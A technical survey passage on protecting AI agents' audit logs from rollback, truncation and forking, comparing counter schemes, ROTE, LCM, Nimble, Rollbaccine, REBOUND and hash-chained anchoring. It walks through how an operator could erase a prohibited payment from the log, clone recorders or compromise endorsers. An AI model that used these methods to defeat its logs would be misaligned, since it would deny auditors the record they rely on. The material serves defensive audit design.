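PALÆMON raises its counter only once per run, however many updates it handles. At startup, it compares the counter, c, with a version number, v, in its encrypted database and exits if they differ. Otherwise, it raises the counter, so that c = v + 1, and begins to accept requests. During an orderly shutdown, it finishes its outstanding work and raises v to match c. After a crash, v is still one behind, so PALÆMON treats the crash as an attack and will not restart. *Trust Management as a Service* justifies this by assuming that machines are well maintained and rarely fail, and that a second instance can take over.

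CRISP uses *optimistic batching*, in which it immediately reports to the program that its data are on disk, collects several writes, and raises the counter once for the whole batch. Until the increment finishes, the host can still undo those writes. Hartono and colleagues put this window at up to twice the counter's write time, or about 40 milliseconds for replay-protected flash.

A program can close the window by calling CRISP and waiting for the counter to catch up. CRISP tracks the counter value assigned to the latest write and the value the counter has reached. If the assigned value is 6 and the counter is at 5, the call returns only when the counter reaches 6. If the payment tool makes this call before it releases any money, the host can still discard the newest log entry during the window, but that entry describes a payment that was never made. Hartono and colleagues therefore treat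 a rollback inside the window as equivalent to an ordinary crash.

They tested the calls with a simulated flash counter and a program that only wrote to disk. Without any calls, an average batch contained 206 writes and took 63 milliseconds. When 1% of writes triggered a call, the average batch shrank to 47 writes and 34 milliseconds, and throughput fell to 31% of its former level. At 20%, a batch contained about four writes. A more realistic test used a certificate service that wrote to disk less often, and there, triggering a call on 20% of writes caused a negligible slowdown. An agent resembles the certificate service more than the disk test, since it spends much of its time waiting for a language model. Its recorder could batch entries about files the agent has read and wait for the counter only before a payment or an email goes out.

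### Which machines still have a counter

The SGX counter depended on a helper program, the Platform Services Enclave. According to an Intel support note last reviewed in August 2021, this program is not available to enclaves on server hardware. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, from the same month, adds that Intel removed the counter from its Linux software starting with version 2.9 of the development kit but kept it on Windows 10. Briongos and colleagues confirm in 2026 that hardware counters are unavailable for SGX in the cloud, and note that Intel has deprecated SGX itself in its latest desktop processors. An AI company that runs its agents on servers will therefore need another source for its counter.

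Intel notes that some cloud providers use a TPM. The enclave reaches it by calling a function in the untrusted part of the application, so every reading passes through the host and needs a signature and a nonce. The host could also offer a software imitation of the device. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) rule this out in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* by assuming that counters are authenticated and cannot be virtualised. An auditor would have to verify that assumption.

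Intel's notes cover only SGX, so they do not settle what a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, or an AWS Nitro Enclave, can rely on. Fernandez and colleagues say that trusted hardware, such as SGX and AMD's SEV, does not by itself protect against rollback or second copies. On any of these platforms, the auditor therefore needs to know which counter the recorder uses, where it is and who can reset it. A valid attestation of the recorder does not establish this unless the attested code also fixes the counter's identity.

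It also matters who sets up the counter. Hartono and colleagues assume that this step is trustworthy, either because it happens inside enclaves or because the operator of the protected application controls it. Trusting the operator makes sense there because their adversary is the cloud provider. In an audit, the operator is under suspicion, so the auditor or another outsider should pair the recorder with its counter.

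Moving an enclave to a new machine can also undo the protection. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an enclave whose saved state is readable on both machines, for example because a key server supplies the encryption key. On the old machine, the enclave has saved several versions, numbered from 1. The host moves it without its counter and tells it to shut down. The enclave finds no counter on the new machine and creates one, which reads 1. The host can now restart it with version 1 from the old machine, and the numbers will match.

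### ROTE: counters in other machines' memory

Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE believing that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but that a group of machines can protect one another. Each machine in the group runs a system service called the *Rollback Enclave*. Programs that need protection, such as the recorder, run in their own enclaves and get counter values from the Rollback Enclave on their machine. The group keeps the counters in enclave memory, which is fast and does not wear out.

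Matetic and colleagues set out the update protocol in their slides. Applied to the recorder, it runs as follows.

1. The recorder asks the Rollback Enclave on its own machine, A, to raise its counter from 939 to 940.
2. A updates the recorder's counter in a local table. It then raises a second counter, which tracks the version of A's own state.
3. A signs the new value of the second counter and sends it to the Rollback Enclaves on the other machines.
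4. Each of them stores the value in its own table and returns an *echo*.
5. A checks the echoes and sends each one back to the machine it came from.
6. Each machine checks the returned echo and sends a final acknowledgement.
7. A checks the acknowledgements, seals its new state to disk and confirms the increment. The recorder then seals (940, h_940).

Steps 5 and 6 guard against restarts during the protocol. A machine that restarted after step 4 would have lost the value from its memory, so it could not validate its own echo when the echo came back.

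After a restart, A sets up new session keys with the other machines and unseals the file that its host offers. It requests the value that each of them holds for A and compares the highest with the value in the file. The replies carry A's signature, so a compromised machine can return an outdated value but cannot forge a higher one. The other machines also send A the values they hold for the rest of the group, so A can rebuild its table. Finally, the recorder compares the number in its own sealed file with the one in A's table.

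ROTE does not remove the crash ambiguity, because the group's values and A's sealed file still change at different times. A crash between steps 6 and 7 leaves A with a file that is one version behind.

### How many machines ROTE needs

ROTE has to work when some machines do not answer and others are compromised. The formula is

n = f + 2u + 1

where n is the number of machines holding the counter, f the number whose enclave hardware the attacker has compromised, and u the number that may be unreachable at any time. Since u machines may stay silent, A can wait for at most n − u replies. That number of replies is the *quorum*.

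With f = 1 and u = 1, the formula gives four machines (B, C, D and E) and a quorum of three. Suppose E is offline when the counter rises to 940, so B, C and D store 940 and E still has 939. Later A restarts while D is offline, and gets replies from B, C and E. If B is the compromised machine, it may return an old signed 939. E also returns 939, because it missed the update. C returns 940. A takes the highest value and rejects a sealed file numbered 939.

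This works for any f and u because any two quorums of n − u machines share at least n − 2u = f + 1 members. At most f of those are compromised, so at least one honest machine that took part in the update will also take part in the recovery. To tolerate two compromised and two unreachable machines, the group needs seven members and a quorum of five.

Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, points out that a compromised machine can also go silent. A group that must keep working when this happens needs u to be at least f, which means at least 3f + 1 machines. A smaller group still protects its data, but a single attacker can halt it. For example, with f = 1 and u = 0, two machines satisfy the formula, and either can block every update.

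The blog also shows why better enclave software cannot bring the number of machines below 3f + 1 if the enclaves have no memory that survives a restart. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, where the attacker controls B's host and the network delays all messages between A and C. A and B agree that entry 940 is the prohibited transfer. The attacker then resets B to its initial state, and B's enclave, still running correct code, agrees with C that entry 940 is something harmless. A and C cannot wait for each other because neither can tell whether the other has failed.

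### When every member restarts

Matetic and colleagues state that the only way to violate integrity in ROTE is to reset all participating platforms to their initial state. If every machine restarts together, no running enclave holds the current values, and each host can give its enclave an old file. If the group then starts over, old sealed data can match the new counters.

Decentralized Thoughts describes a way to make such an event visible. Each enclave creates a new key whenever it starts, and the remaining members must admit it before it can rejoin the group. A group of 2f + 1 machines can do this safely while at least f + 1 keep running, so a group of three (f = 1) needs two running. If too many restart at once, the group halts, and an outside authority has to decide on the new membership.

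Who owns the machines matters for an audit, because an operator that keeps them all in its own data centre can easily restart the whole group. Matetic and colleagues' result implies that a single member the operator cannot reset would rule out a complete reset. The operator could still halt the group by blocking messages.

Outside members slow down counter updates. In 2017, Matetic and colleagues reported 1 to 2 milliseconds for an update on a fast local network, and their simulations of up to 20 machines on such a network stayed within a few milliseconds. Their chart for groups of two to six machines in different regions has a scale from 200 to 1,400 milliseconds. An independent group spread over long distances would therefore be slower than many of the hardware counters it replaces. The delay is tolerable before a payment but too long before every file an agent opens.

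### Two copies of one recorder

Counters detect old files, but they do not stop the host from forking the log by starting the recorder twice. Both copies can open the same sealed file. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) notes that the copies also have the same identity in an attestation.

The host needs both copies running at once. Suppose it starts recorders R1 and R2 from (939, h_939) while the counter reads 939. R1 records the prohibited transfer, raises the counter to 940 and releases the payment. R2 records a harmless action and raises the counter to 941. If R2 seals whatever value the counter returns, its file holds 941 and omits the transfer. At the next restart, only R2's file matches the counter. If the host had started R2 only after R1 sealed its new state, R2 would have had to load that state, which includes the transfer.

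R2 could have detected that another copy was active, because it started from 939 and received 941 instead of 940. PALÆMON makes this check at startup and exits if the counter is higher than v + 1. A recorder that raises the counter for every entry can make the check each time. But a copy that only answers questions never raises the counter, so it can keep showing an old log until something makes it consult the counter.

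Of the 14 vulnerable designs in Briongos and colleagues' survey, three used a monotonic counter. Seven saved no state, which protects them from rollback but not from copying. Databases, the designs in the survey most similar to an agent's log, did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. *No Forking Way*, by the same team, also demonstrates an attack on BI-SGX, an open-source application to which other researchers had proposed adding a counter to prevent rollback. The version with the counter was still vulnerable to copying.

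ROTE is vulnerable to copying during group setup, because the host could create two groups and connect different programs to each. According to *No Forking Way*, ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this. Like the person who pairs a hardware counter, this administrator should not work for the operator.

Fernandez and colleagues prevent copies with *leases*, permissions to run that expire after a few seconds. A program must renew its lease at least once a second and before any call that could send data out, so a copy without a lease cannot reveal anything. The service that grants the leases is itself protected from copying by a hardware counter on each of its machines. A new instance raises the counter, writes its own identifier into it, and waits long enough for the previous instance to notice the change and stop. The team tested this election with a model checker, within small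 limits, and found no case of two instances leading at once. Protecting a MariaDB database in this way added less than 12% to its response time.

*No Forking Way* also introduces CloneBuster, which detects copies of an enclave without a counter or an outside party. Each copy fills the same part of the processor's cache with its own data and times how long the data take to read back. If another copy is running, the two push out each other's data and the reads slow down. In tests, CloneBuster reached an F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms, of up to 0.999 out of 1. It slowed applications by at most 4%. CloneBuster does not detect rollback, so *No Forking Way* recommends using it with a counter.

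### LCM: the clients keep the latest state

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), the system that Brandenburger and colleagues built in 2017, puts the evidence in the hands of the people or programs that use the enclave. Each client stores the sequence number of its last operation, t, and the hash of the history up to that point, h. It sends both with its next request. The enclave keeps a table of the last values it gave each client, and halts if they differ. Otherwise it performs the operation, o, for client i, raises t by one and computes

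h_new = H(h_old ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i)

It returns the result with the new t and h. Each client stores only a few values and does not have to check the other clients' operations.

For example, client 1 performs operation 11, client 2 performs operation 12 and client 3 performs operation 13. The host then restarts the enclave from the state after operation 11. If client 2 calls next, it sends 12 and h_12, which the enclave's old table does not contain, so the enclave halts. If client 1 calls first, its values match and it gets an answer based on the old state. The enclave then detects the rollback only when client 2 or client 3 calls again.

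The host could instead run two copies and keep client 1 on one and the other two clients on the other. Neither copy would detect a mismatch, but the host could never reunite the clients without exposing itself. Brandenburger and colleagues call this guarantee *fork-linearizability*. LCM also gives the isolated client a warning sign. Every reply includes the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients have seen, and for client 1 that number stops rising while its own operations continue.

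LCM also resolves the crash ambiguity. If a client gets no reply, it resends its request, marked as a retry. If the crash came before the enclave saved its state, the client's values still match and the enclave performs the operation. If the crash came afterwards, the enclave's table is one operation ahead of the client. Because the request is marked as a retry, the enclave accepts the difference and resends the saved result.

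Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM on a small database in an SGX enclave. With batching, LCM kept 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same database without rollback protection. A version that waited 60 milliseconds per operation, to imitate a hardware counter, completed only about 12 operations per second. These tests did not force each write to disk, so a crash could have lost recent data. When they forced every write to disk, LCM with batching kept 71% to 75% of the throughput of the unprotected database with batching.

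LCM assumes that all clients follow the protocol and trust one another. If the operator's agents are the only clients, the operator can edit the values they store. An administrator also creates the keys that protect the saved state, and an operator under audit should not have that job either. LCM is more useful for an audit if the auditor is also a client. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that clients can send dummy operations at regular intervals to learn whether their earlier operations have become stable, and an auditor could do this every hour. If the auditor's last dummy operation came after entry 950 of the payment log and the host then rolled the recorder back to entry 939, the recorder would halt at the auditor's next call.

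## Nimble: a replicated ledger that returns the latest log head

An audit enclave can use a monotonic counter to check how many entries a log should have, but not to tell apart two different logs of 960 entries. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloud service that keeps the content of the latest entry as well as its number. The service was built for programs that run in enclaves, save their state to cloud storage and need to check after a restart whether they got the latest version back. The paper does not cover audits or AI agents, but the design carries over to the payment example because the recorder is such a program and the log head is the state it has to protect.

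### Endorsers, coordinators and storage

A ledger service needs trusted code to stop anyone from passing off an old entry as the latest, but not to keep running. A malicious cloud provider can switch the service off whatever the code does, and an honest one has its own reasons to keep it going. Angel and colleagues therefore put only the rollback protection inside enclaves.

The trusted program is the *endorser*. For each ledger, it keeps in memory the *tail*, t, which consists of the latest block and a hash of the previous tail, and the *height*, h, which is the number of blocks. When it starts, it generates a signing key, and a remote attestation shows that the key belongs to genuine endorser code. The endorser can add a block and read out the tail, but it has no function for restoring an earlier state.

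Everything else is untrusted. *Coordinators* pass requests between customers and endorsers and keep no state of their own, so any coordinator can take over from another. The full ledger is a hash chain in ordinary cloud storage. Each Nimble instance runs several endorsers (three in the tests) and has a permanent identifier, id, which is the hash of its first endorsers' public keys.

### One append and one read

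Suppose the ledger holds the first 939 log heads and the agent requests the prohibited transfer. The recorder adds the new head as follows.

1. The recorder computes h_940 and signs it together with the ledger's label and the number 940. It sends the coordinator the head, this signature and 940, which is the position where the block must go.
2. The coordinator writes the block to cloud storage at position 940.
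3. The coordinator sends the same request to the endorsers e1, e2 and e3.
4. Each endorser checks that its own height is 939. It then replaces t with (H(t), block), raises h to 940, and signs the new tail and height together with id and the label.
5. When two endorsers have returned matching signatures, the coordinator bundles them into a *receipt* for the recorder.
6. The recorder checks the signatures, confirms that the keys belong to attested endorsers, and lets the payment go out.

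A receipt needs signatures from a majority of the endorsers (⌊n/2⌋ + 1 of n), such as two of three or three of five. An endorser that missed an earlier block rejects the coordinator's request and returns its own height, and the coordinator sends it the missing blocks from storage.

The recorder's signature in step 1 is necessary because endorsers do not check who sends a request. Without it, the provider could add invented blocks or repeat a genuine one at a later position. The provider can still append junk blocks, but they will lack valid signatures, so the recorder or the next audit will stop when it reaches one.

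By the time of the audit the ledger has 960 blocks. The audit enclave reads the latest one in these steps.

1. The auditor sends the audit enclave a nonce, N.
2. The enclave asks the coordinator for the latest block under the label, and includes N in the request.
3. The coordinator forwards the request to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser signs its tail and height together with id, the label and N.
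5. The coordinator returns the block, the number 960 and a receipt with two matching signatures.
6. The enclave checks the receipt, N and the recorder's signature on h_960. It then recomputes the hash chain over the log that the host supplied and compares the result with h_960.

A log cut to 939 entries ends in h_939 and fails this comparison. The enclave can attach the receipt to its answer so the auditor can check the receipt too. The recorder could be switched off during the read, whereas an audit that uses a hardware counter needs the recorder to read the counter.

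The nonce stops the coordinator from returning an old receipt, and the majority rule stops it from assembling a new receipt for an old block. Suppose e1 and e2 signed block 960 while e3 still has 959. Any two of the three endorsers include e1 or e2, so no pair will sign 959 as the latest. Angel and colleagues call this guarantee *linearizability*, meaning that a read must reflect every append that finished before the read began. In the audit, the head therefore covers every payment that the recorder released before the auditor sent N.

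When an agent appends often, a read can fail because one endorser has the newest block and another does not, so their signatures do not match. After several failed attempts, the coordinator attaches the read to the next append, and each endorser carries out both in a single step. The auditor therefore does not have to pause the agent.

### Crashes and second copies

The recorder can avoid mistaking a crash for an attack by writing each new entry and its signed head to the ordinary disk before it appends the head to the ledger. It releases the payment only after the append. If the machine crashes between the two writes, the restarted recorder completes the append. If the disk is behind the ledger, the recorder stops.

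With only a counter, this order let the host swap one file numbered 940 for another. The ledger stores the hash of one specific entry 940, so the other file fails the comparison.

Two copies of the recorder that start from entry 939 will both try to append at position 940. At most one can get a majority. The other receives no receipt, so it never releases its payment. Nimble cannot detect a transfer that the agent makes without going through the recorder, because that transfer produces no append.

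### Replacing the endorsers

An endorser that stops loses its memory and cannot rejoin, so a cloud provider has to replace endorsers after failures and during maintenance. ROTE has no protocol for this. Replacement is unsafe if the provider starts a new group while the old one can still sign. The old group could stay at entry 939 and answer every auditor's nonce with a valid receipt while the recorder works with the new group and reaches entry 960. Replacement is also unsafe if the provider starts the new group from an old state.

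Nimble replaces the whole group of endorsers at once. Angel and colleagues also considered two standard alternatives. If the endorsers kept the membership list in their shared state, they would have to process every operation on every ledger in one common order, which is slow. If each ledger had its own membership list, one replacement would require a separate change to each of perhaps millions of ledgers. Suppose Nimble is replacing e1, e2 and e3 with e4, e5 and e6, and that e1 and e2 hold 960 blocks while e3 holds 959.

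1. *Finalize.* The coordinator sends the new group's public keys to a majority of the old endorsers, say e2 and e3. Each signs its table of tails together with id and the keys of both groups, and then erases its signing key.
2. *Initialize.* The coordinator gives the new endorsers a table of tails, the old group's keys and id. They accept whatever they receive and sign it, but do not serve customers yet.
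3. *Activate.* The coordinator shows each new endorser the signatures from the earlier phases. The endorser checks that a majority of the old group finalized in favour of this new group, and that a majority of the new group loaded the same table. It also checks that the new table follows from the old ones, by adding blocks that the coordinator supplies to each old table until it equals the new one.

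This last check can only add blocks. The coordinator can raise e3's table from 959 to 960, but it cannot lower e2's table, so the new group has to start from at least 960. Every append that has a receipt reached a majority of the old group, and at least one member of that majority must be among the finalized endorsers.

After the first phase, only e1 can still sign, and one signature out of three is not enough for a receipt. The provider also cannot create two successor groups, because each would need finalize signatures from a majority of the old group. The two majorities would share an endorser, and an endorser finalizes only once, for one successor.

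An auditor who returns after several replacements needs only the original id. Every signature covers both id and the current group's keys, and the coordinator supplies those keys with their attestations.

### What Angel and colleagues proved and measured

Angel and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove the safety of Nimble's core protocol, in which the group of endorsers is fixed. They give proof sketches in prose for the replacement of endorsers. All of these arguments assume that the enclaves work as intended. The endorsers that actually run are written in Rust and C++, not Dafny.

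Nimble has about 2,300 lines of trusted code, compared with 1,100 for ROTE and 55,500 for the Confidential Consortium Framework, a larger ledger system. Angel and colleagues advise using these counts only as a rough guide, because they exclude existing libraries and the systems are written in different languages. Still, an auditor could plausibly have someone review 2,300 lines.

Tests of Nimble ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with three endorsers in separate availability zones, so that the failure of one data centre would not stop the service. The figures below are for endorsers in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines.

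| Storage under the ledger | Median time per append | Peak appends per second | Peak reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory, one copy | under 2.5 ms | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Azure Table, copied across regions | 30–40 ms | about 2,600 | about 50,000 |

The in-memory store loses its data when it fails, so its row is a best case. With Azure Table, some appends took up to two seconds. The peak rates are totals across many ledgers. A recorder that waits 30 to 40 milliseconds for each receipt can add only 25 to 33 entries a second to its own ledger, which is enough for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

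The service stops while it replaces its endorsers. Replacement took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million, because the endorsers hash and transfer the whole table. Angel and colleagues suggest dividing the ledgers among separate groups to shorten the interruption.

In their largest test, Angel and colleagues connected Nimble to the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which keeps a log similar to an agent's. HDFS spreads large files over many machines, writes every change to an edit log and replays that log after a restart. The work took three person-months and 1,689 lines of Java. Their version appends to the ledger only once per 100 operations. At peak load, the host had tens of milliseconds in which it could undo the latest operations unnoticed. Some file operations became two to three times slower, but most of the data-processing jobs they ran on it took about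 as long as before.

### When the audited company runs the ledger

Nimble's threat model includes a malicious provider that attacks through software or the network. It excludes physical attacks, because current enclaves do not withstand an attacker with access to the machine. Angel and colleagues consider this reasonable because customers who rent enclaves in a cloud already accept that risk, but an auditor has not accepted it. If the operator rents both the agent's machines and the ledger from an independent cloud company, it would need that company's help to tamper with the hardware. If the operator runs the endorsers in its own data centre, or is itself the cloud company, as Google was in the pilot of Double Blind Evals, it has physical access to all of them.

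The operator would not have to compromise every endorser. Suppose it extracts e1's signing key. After entry 939, its coordinator stops sending blocks to e3, while e1 and e2 continue to 960. At the audit, e3 truthfully signs 939 as its latest height, the operator signs the same height with e1's key, and the receipt is valid. Nimble's majority rule is ROTE's formula, n = f + 2u + 1, with f = 0, so it allows for endorsers that fail but not for any that are compromised. Allowing for a compromised endorser as well takes a larger group, as in ROTE. An auditor could also ask that outside organisations host enough of the endorsers to deny the operator a majority, though this would slow appends.

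As with ROTE's groups, the operator could create two instances of Nimble, or two ledgers within one instance, and run a copy of the recorder on each. Both ledgers would return valid receipts. The auditor therefore has to note id, the label and the recorder's public key before the first entry, and the audit enclave has to reject any other values.

If most of the endorsers crash together, nobody can produce a valid receipt under the old id again. That is much safer than ROTE, where resetting every machine can make old files match. To recover, Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own snapshots of the latest tails and ask the provider to start a new instance from one of them. They note that the provider cannot do this without the customer. In an audit, however, the customer is the operator, who might want to restart from an old snapshot. The new instance has new endorsers and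 therefore a new id, so an auditor who insists on the old id will notice the restart. The auditor should also keep a snapshot, because it limits how far back the restart can go.

Customers can review each update to the endorser's code, but Angel and colleagues know of no way to prove that an update arrived before someone exploited the flaw it fixes.

### Rollbaccine: protecting the disk

Connecting HDFS to Nimble took months because programmers had to find every point where important state reaches the disk. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) avoids that work by protecting the whole disk. Rollbaccine is a Linux kernel module that sits below the file system and intercepts every write. The application runs unchanged in a confidential virtual machine, and at least one backup, also a confidential machine, keeps a copy of the disk.

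When a write must survive a crash, a program *flushes* it, which means that it waits until the disk confirms the write. Rollbaccine makes flushed writes wait for the backup too, and copies the rest in the background because waiting for every copy would slow the application. Both machines also keep checksums of the disk's contents in enclave memory. After a restart, a machine fetches the current checksums from the other one, scans its own disk and replaces whatever is out of date.

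Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback *detection*, which prevents a program from running on old data but may leave it unable to continue, from rollback *resistance*, which also recovers the lost data. Resistance is valuable for an agent's log because, if the operator restores the recorder's disk to entry 939, Rollbaccine recovers the other 21 entries, including the transfer.

In tests with the PostgreSQL database, throughput fell by 15% and latency rose by 19%. A mail-server workload that flushes constantly lost 71% of its throughput. Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than the Nimble version of HDFS on operations that write. For that comparison, they had Nimble append after every operation, which cut its speed to fewer than 100 operations a second. They chose this setting because batches of 100 give the host time to undo writes that HDFS has already reported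 as safe. A file system needs the extra speed, but a single agent would hardly notice the difference.

Rollbaccine works with unmodified programs only if they already flush at the right moments. Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that counts wrong password guesses but does not flush the count. An attacker can crash the machine before the count reaches the disk and then keep guessing. Likewise, if a recorder releases the payment before flushing entry 940, the host can crash the machine in between. The entry is then lost, and Rollbaccine treats this as an ordinary crash.

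Rollbaccine also protects the log only on the recorder's own machine. Nimble gives the auditor a signed receipt for the latest head, but Rollbaccine acts as an ordinary disk and issues no receipt. If the host copies the log to a separate audit enclave, it can shorten the copy on the way. To prevent this, the audit program would have to run in the recorder's virtual machine or get the log from the recorder over an encrypted channel that ends inside both enclaves.

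Attacking all the machines at once does not get old data accepted, but it can destroy the log. Chu and colleagues expect that a cloud provider would avoid this because its customers would notice and act. But an operator hiding a prohibited transfer may well prefer a destroyed log to a complete one. Recovery also relies on the customer, or on a fault-tolerant outside service, to give each restarted machine a new identity, so that an old copy cannot continue alongside it. In an audit, the operator should not assign these identities.

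### Restoring a backup without erasing the log

An operator sometimes has a good reason to restore an earlier state. Suppose the agent deletes a customer database by mistake at entry 955, and the operator wants to restore it from the previous evening's backup, made when the log had 900 entries. If the backup also includes the log, restoring it removes the last 60 entries, including the records of both the deletion and the transfer at entry 940. Nimble cannot distinguish this from a rollback attack, so the recorder will not start. An operator who cannot recover from an ordinary accident is likely to switch the protection off.

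*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents REBOUND, a system that allows such restores but records them. An isolated, attested program called the *reference monitor* has to approve every change of state. The monitor maintains three append-only Merkle trees: a catalogue of all versions of each object, a register of named snapshots, and an audit log. It hashes the three roots into a single root, R, and seals R with a monotonic counter. Auditors have to trust the monitor and the hardware, but not the application or its own logs.

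In this scheme, restoring an old version moves the counter forward. Suppose the counter is at 57 and the operator wants the database version from counter value 40.

1. The monitor writes an intent record to the audit log, with the person who asked, the reason given and the versions concerned.
2. It checks under the current R that version 40 exists and that nobody has withdrawn it.
3. It adds a new version, 58, which has the content hash of version 40 and a pointer back to 40.
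4. It writes a completion record, seals the new root with the number 58, and raises the counter to 58.

Versions 41 to 57 stay in the catalogue, so an auditor can see that the restore took place and which versions it set aside. The check in step 2 must use the current root. If the list of snapshots were outside the protected state, an attacker could show the administrator an old but genuine list and steer the restore to a version with a known flaw.

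Restoring the database should not roll back the agent's log. The recorder can keep its 960 entries and add the restore as entry 961. If the log were part of the restored state, the audit program would have to follow the pointers and also search the entries that the restore set aside, whose content might no longer exist. REBOUND lets administrators *prune* old versions. The monitor adds a permanent marker, a *tombstone*, that bars the version from future restores, and the storage may then delete the data. The hash and the stated reason would remain, but the transfer at entry 940 would be unreadable. The correct answer to the auditor's question would then be "unknown", with the tombstone as the explanation.

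REBOUND's threat model includes insiders who abuse their access, which suits an audit. They can order a harmful restore or delete data, but not without leaving a record. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* does not specify who should be allowed to approve what, but mentions requiring two out of three people to agree as one possibility. An auditor could be one of the three. Whoever requests a restore also gives the reason for it, so the record is good evidence that the restore happened but weak evidence of why.

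The guarantees again depend on a counter that nobody can reset. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not include one, so REBOUND needs a TPM, a hardware security module or a counter service on those platforms. REBOUND writes the sealed state before it raises the counter, which can let a host collect competing files for the next counter value. It therefore raises the counter by two after every crash, which invalidates any file prepared for the skipped value.

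The tests used software releases in GitLab, a platform for building and deploying programs. REBOUND added about 10 seconds to a 220-second build of the SQLite database, and less than a second to a restore that took about 20 seconds. Each protected update took between 0.4 and 1 second per object, against 30 to 40 milliseconds for Nimble, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* attributes much of this to the Merkle-tree library. Such delays are acceptable for nightly backups and new versions of the agent's software, but an operator would want something faster for individual log entries.

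## Hash-chained agent logs with periodic anchoring: the Agent Flight Recorder

With Nimble, the recorder has to wait for a receipt after every entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design in which it hardly waits. The recorder chains its entries on the operator's own machine. After every hundredth entry, the system sends one 32-byte hash to a public blockchain, a database that many unrelated computers maintain jointly and from which the operator cannot remove a value. Storing a log head or root in such a place is called *anchoring*. Anchoring protects old entries well but gives little protection to the newest ones, which are the ones truncation removes.

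### What one event contains

The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores it as an event with eight fields. In the payment example, the event for the prohibited transfer would have the following values.

| Field | Content for entry 940 |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment the model proposed, with the amount and account |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the payment, their verdicts and the policy version |
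| Human approval | Who approved it, what that person saw, and when |
| Execution | The exact call that went to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved, and whether it was running in test or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent, if any, asked for the payment, and with what authority |

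Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, because it varies between providers and versions, and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder encrypts the full content of each event, its *payload*, and stores it separately. The chain links small *event records*, each containing the event's number, the hash of the payload, the hash of the previous record, and a few unencrypted details such as the tool's name and the time. An auditor can therefore check the chain without reading any customer data. The recorder writes everything in one fixed byte format, so the same event always produces the same hash.

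Each payload has its own key. The recorder derives it from an epoch key, which it derives from a master secret. The operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor cannot derive the others. That is enough for a dispute about a known payment, but checking that no prohibited transfer took place requires the key to every payload. An audit enclave is still useful for that check, because the operator can give all the keys to the enclave and none to the auditor.

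The fixed fields also make searches more precise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for one particular policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 lines, only one of them correct, while a lookup in the policy field returned only the correct event. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so the size of the gap means little, but an audit program does need fields it can query exactly.

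### From entries to a public root

The recorder groups events into *epochs* of 100, numbered from 0. One epoch goes through four steps.

1. Each event record, e_i, includes the hash of the one before it, H(e_(i−1)).
2. After the hundredth event, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of the epoch's records. The root for epoch t is M_t.
3. It combines M_t with the result of the previous epoch to get the *epoch root*:

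   R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1)), with R_0 = H(M_0 ‖ 0…0)

The string of zeros stands in for the missing predecessor of epoch 0.
4. A component called the anchorer sends R_t to a contract on the blockchain. The contract, a program of about 30 lines, stores the root, a pointer to the previous root, the epoch number, the sender's account and the time.

To check one event, a verifier hashes the event's record, then computes seven more hashes up the tree to reach M_t. The verifier then combines M_t with R_(t−1) and compares the result with the root on the blockchain.

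If someone deletes an entire epoch from the middle of the log, the next epoch root will not match what remains. No root follows the last epoch, so the chain alone cannot show that it was deleted, just as a chain of entries cannot show that its last entries were deleted. The blockchain contract makes this detectable by storing the latest root, which anyone can look up.

The verifier must also know which contract and account belong to the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish both, for example in a signed statement. If one account anchors two different roots for the same epoch, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. But an operator could run two recorders under two accounts and decide afterwards which one to declare. As with Nimble's identifier, the auditor should note the contract and account before the first entry.

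### Ten positions in a log of 10,000 events

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions. Eight were evenly spaced, and the other two were the last two events, which have the fewest successors to expose a change. At each position they edited the event, deleted it, swapped neighbouring events, or forked the log. They ran the verifier on five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the previous version. The table gives the number of positions, out of ten, at which the verifier detected the tampering.

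| Version of the recorder | Edits noticed | Deletions noticed | Swaps noticed | Forks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Event fields added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash chain added | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Merkle tree added | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anchor added | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

There were no false alarms in any version.

The bare chain missed one edit and one deletion, both of the final event, because no later event holds its hash. Its 90% detection rate for these attacks depends on which positions the team chose, so it is not a probability. Each deletion removed a single event, and only one of the ten removed the end of the log. The same chain would have scored zero if the team had tried only truncations, and 99.99% if they had tried all 10,000 positions.

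With the Merkle tree, the verifier also detected changes to the final event, because the event's hash no longer matched the one the recorder had fixed when it sealed the epoch. This works only if the verifier already has the sealed root or its leaves from a source the attacker cannot reach. In the version without an anchor, nothing leaves the machine, so an operator can delete the final event and rebuild the last tree over the other 99 events, or delete the last epoch together with its root, and the remaining log will be consistent.

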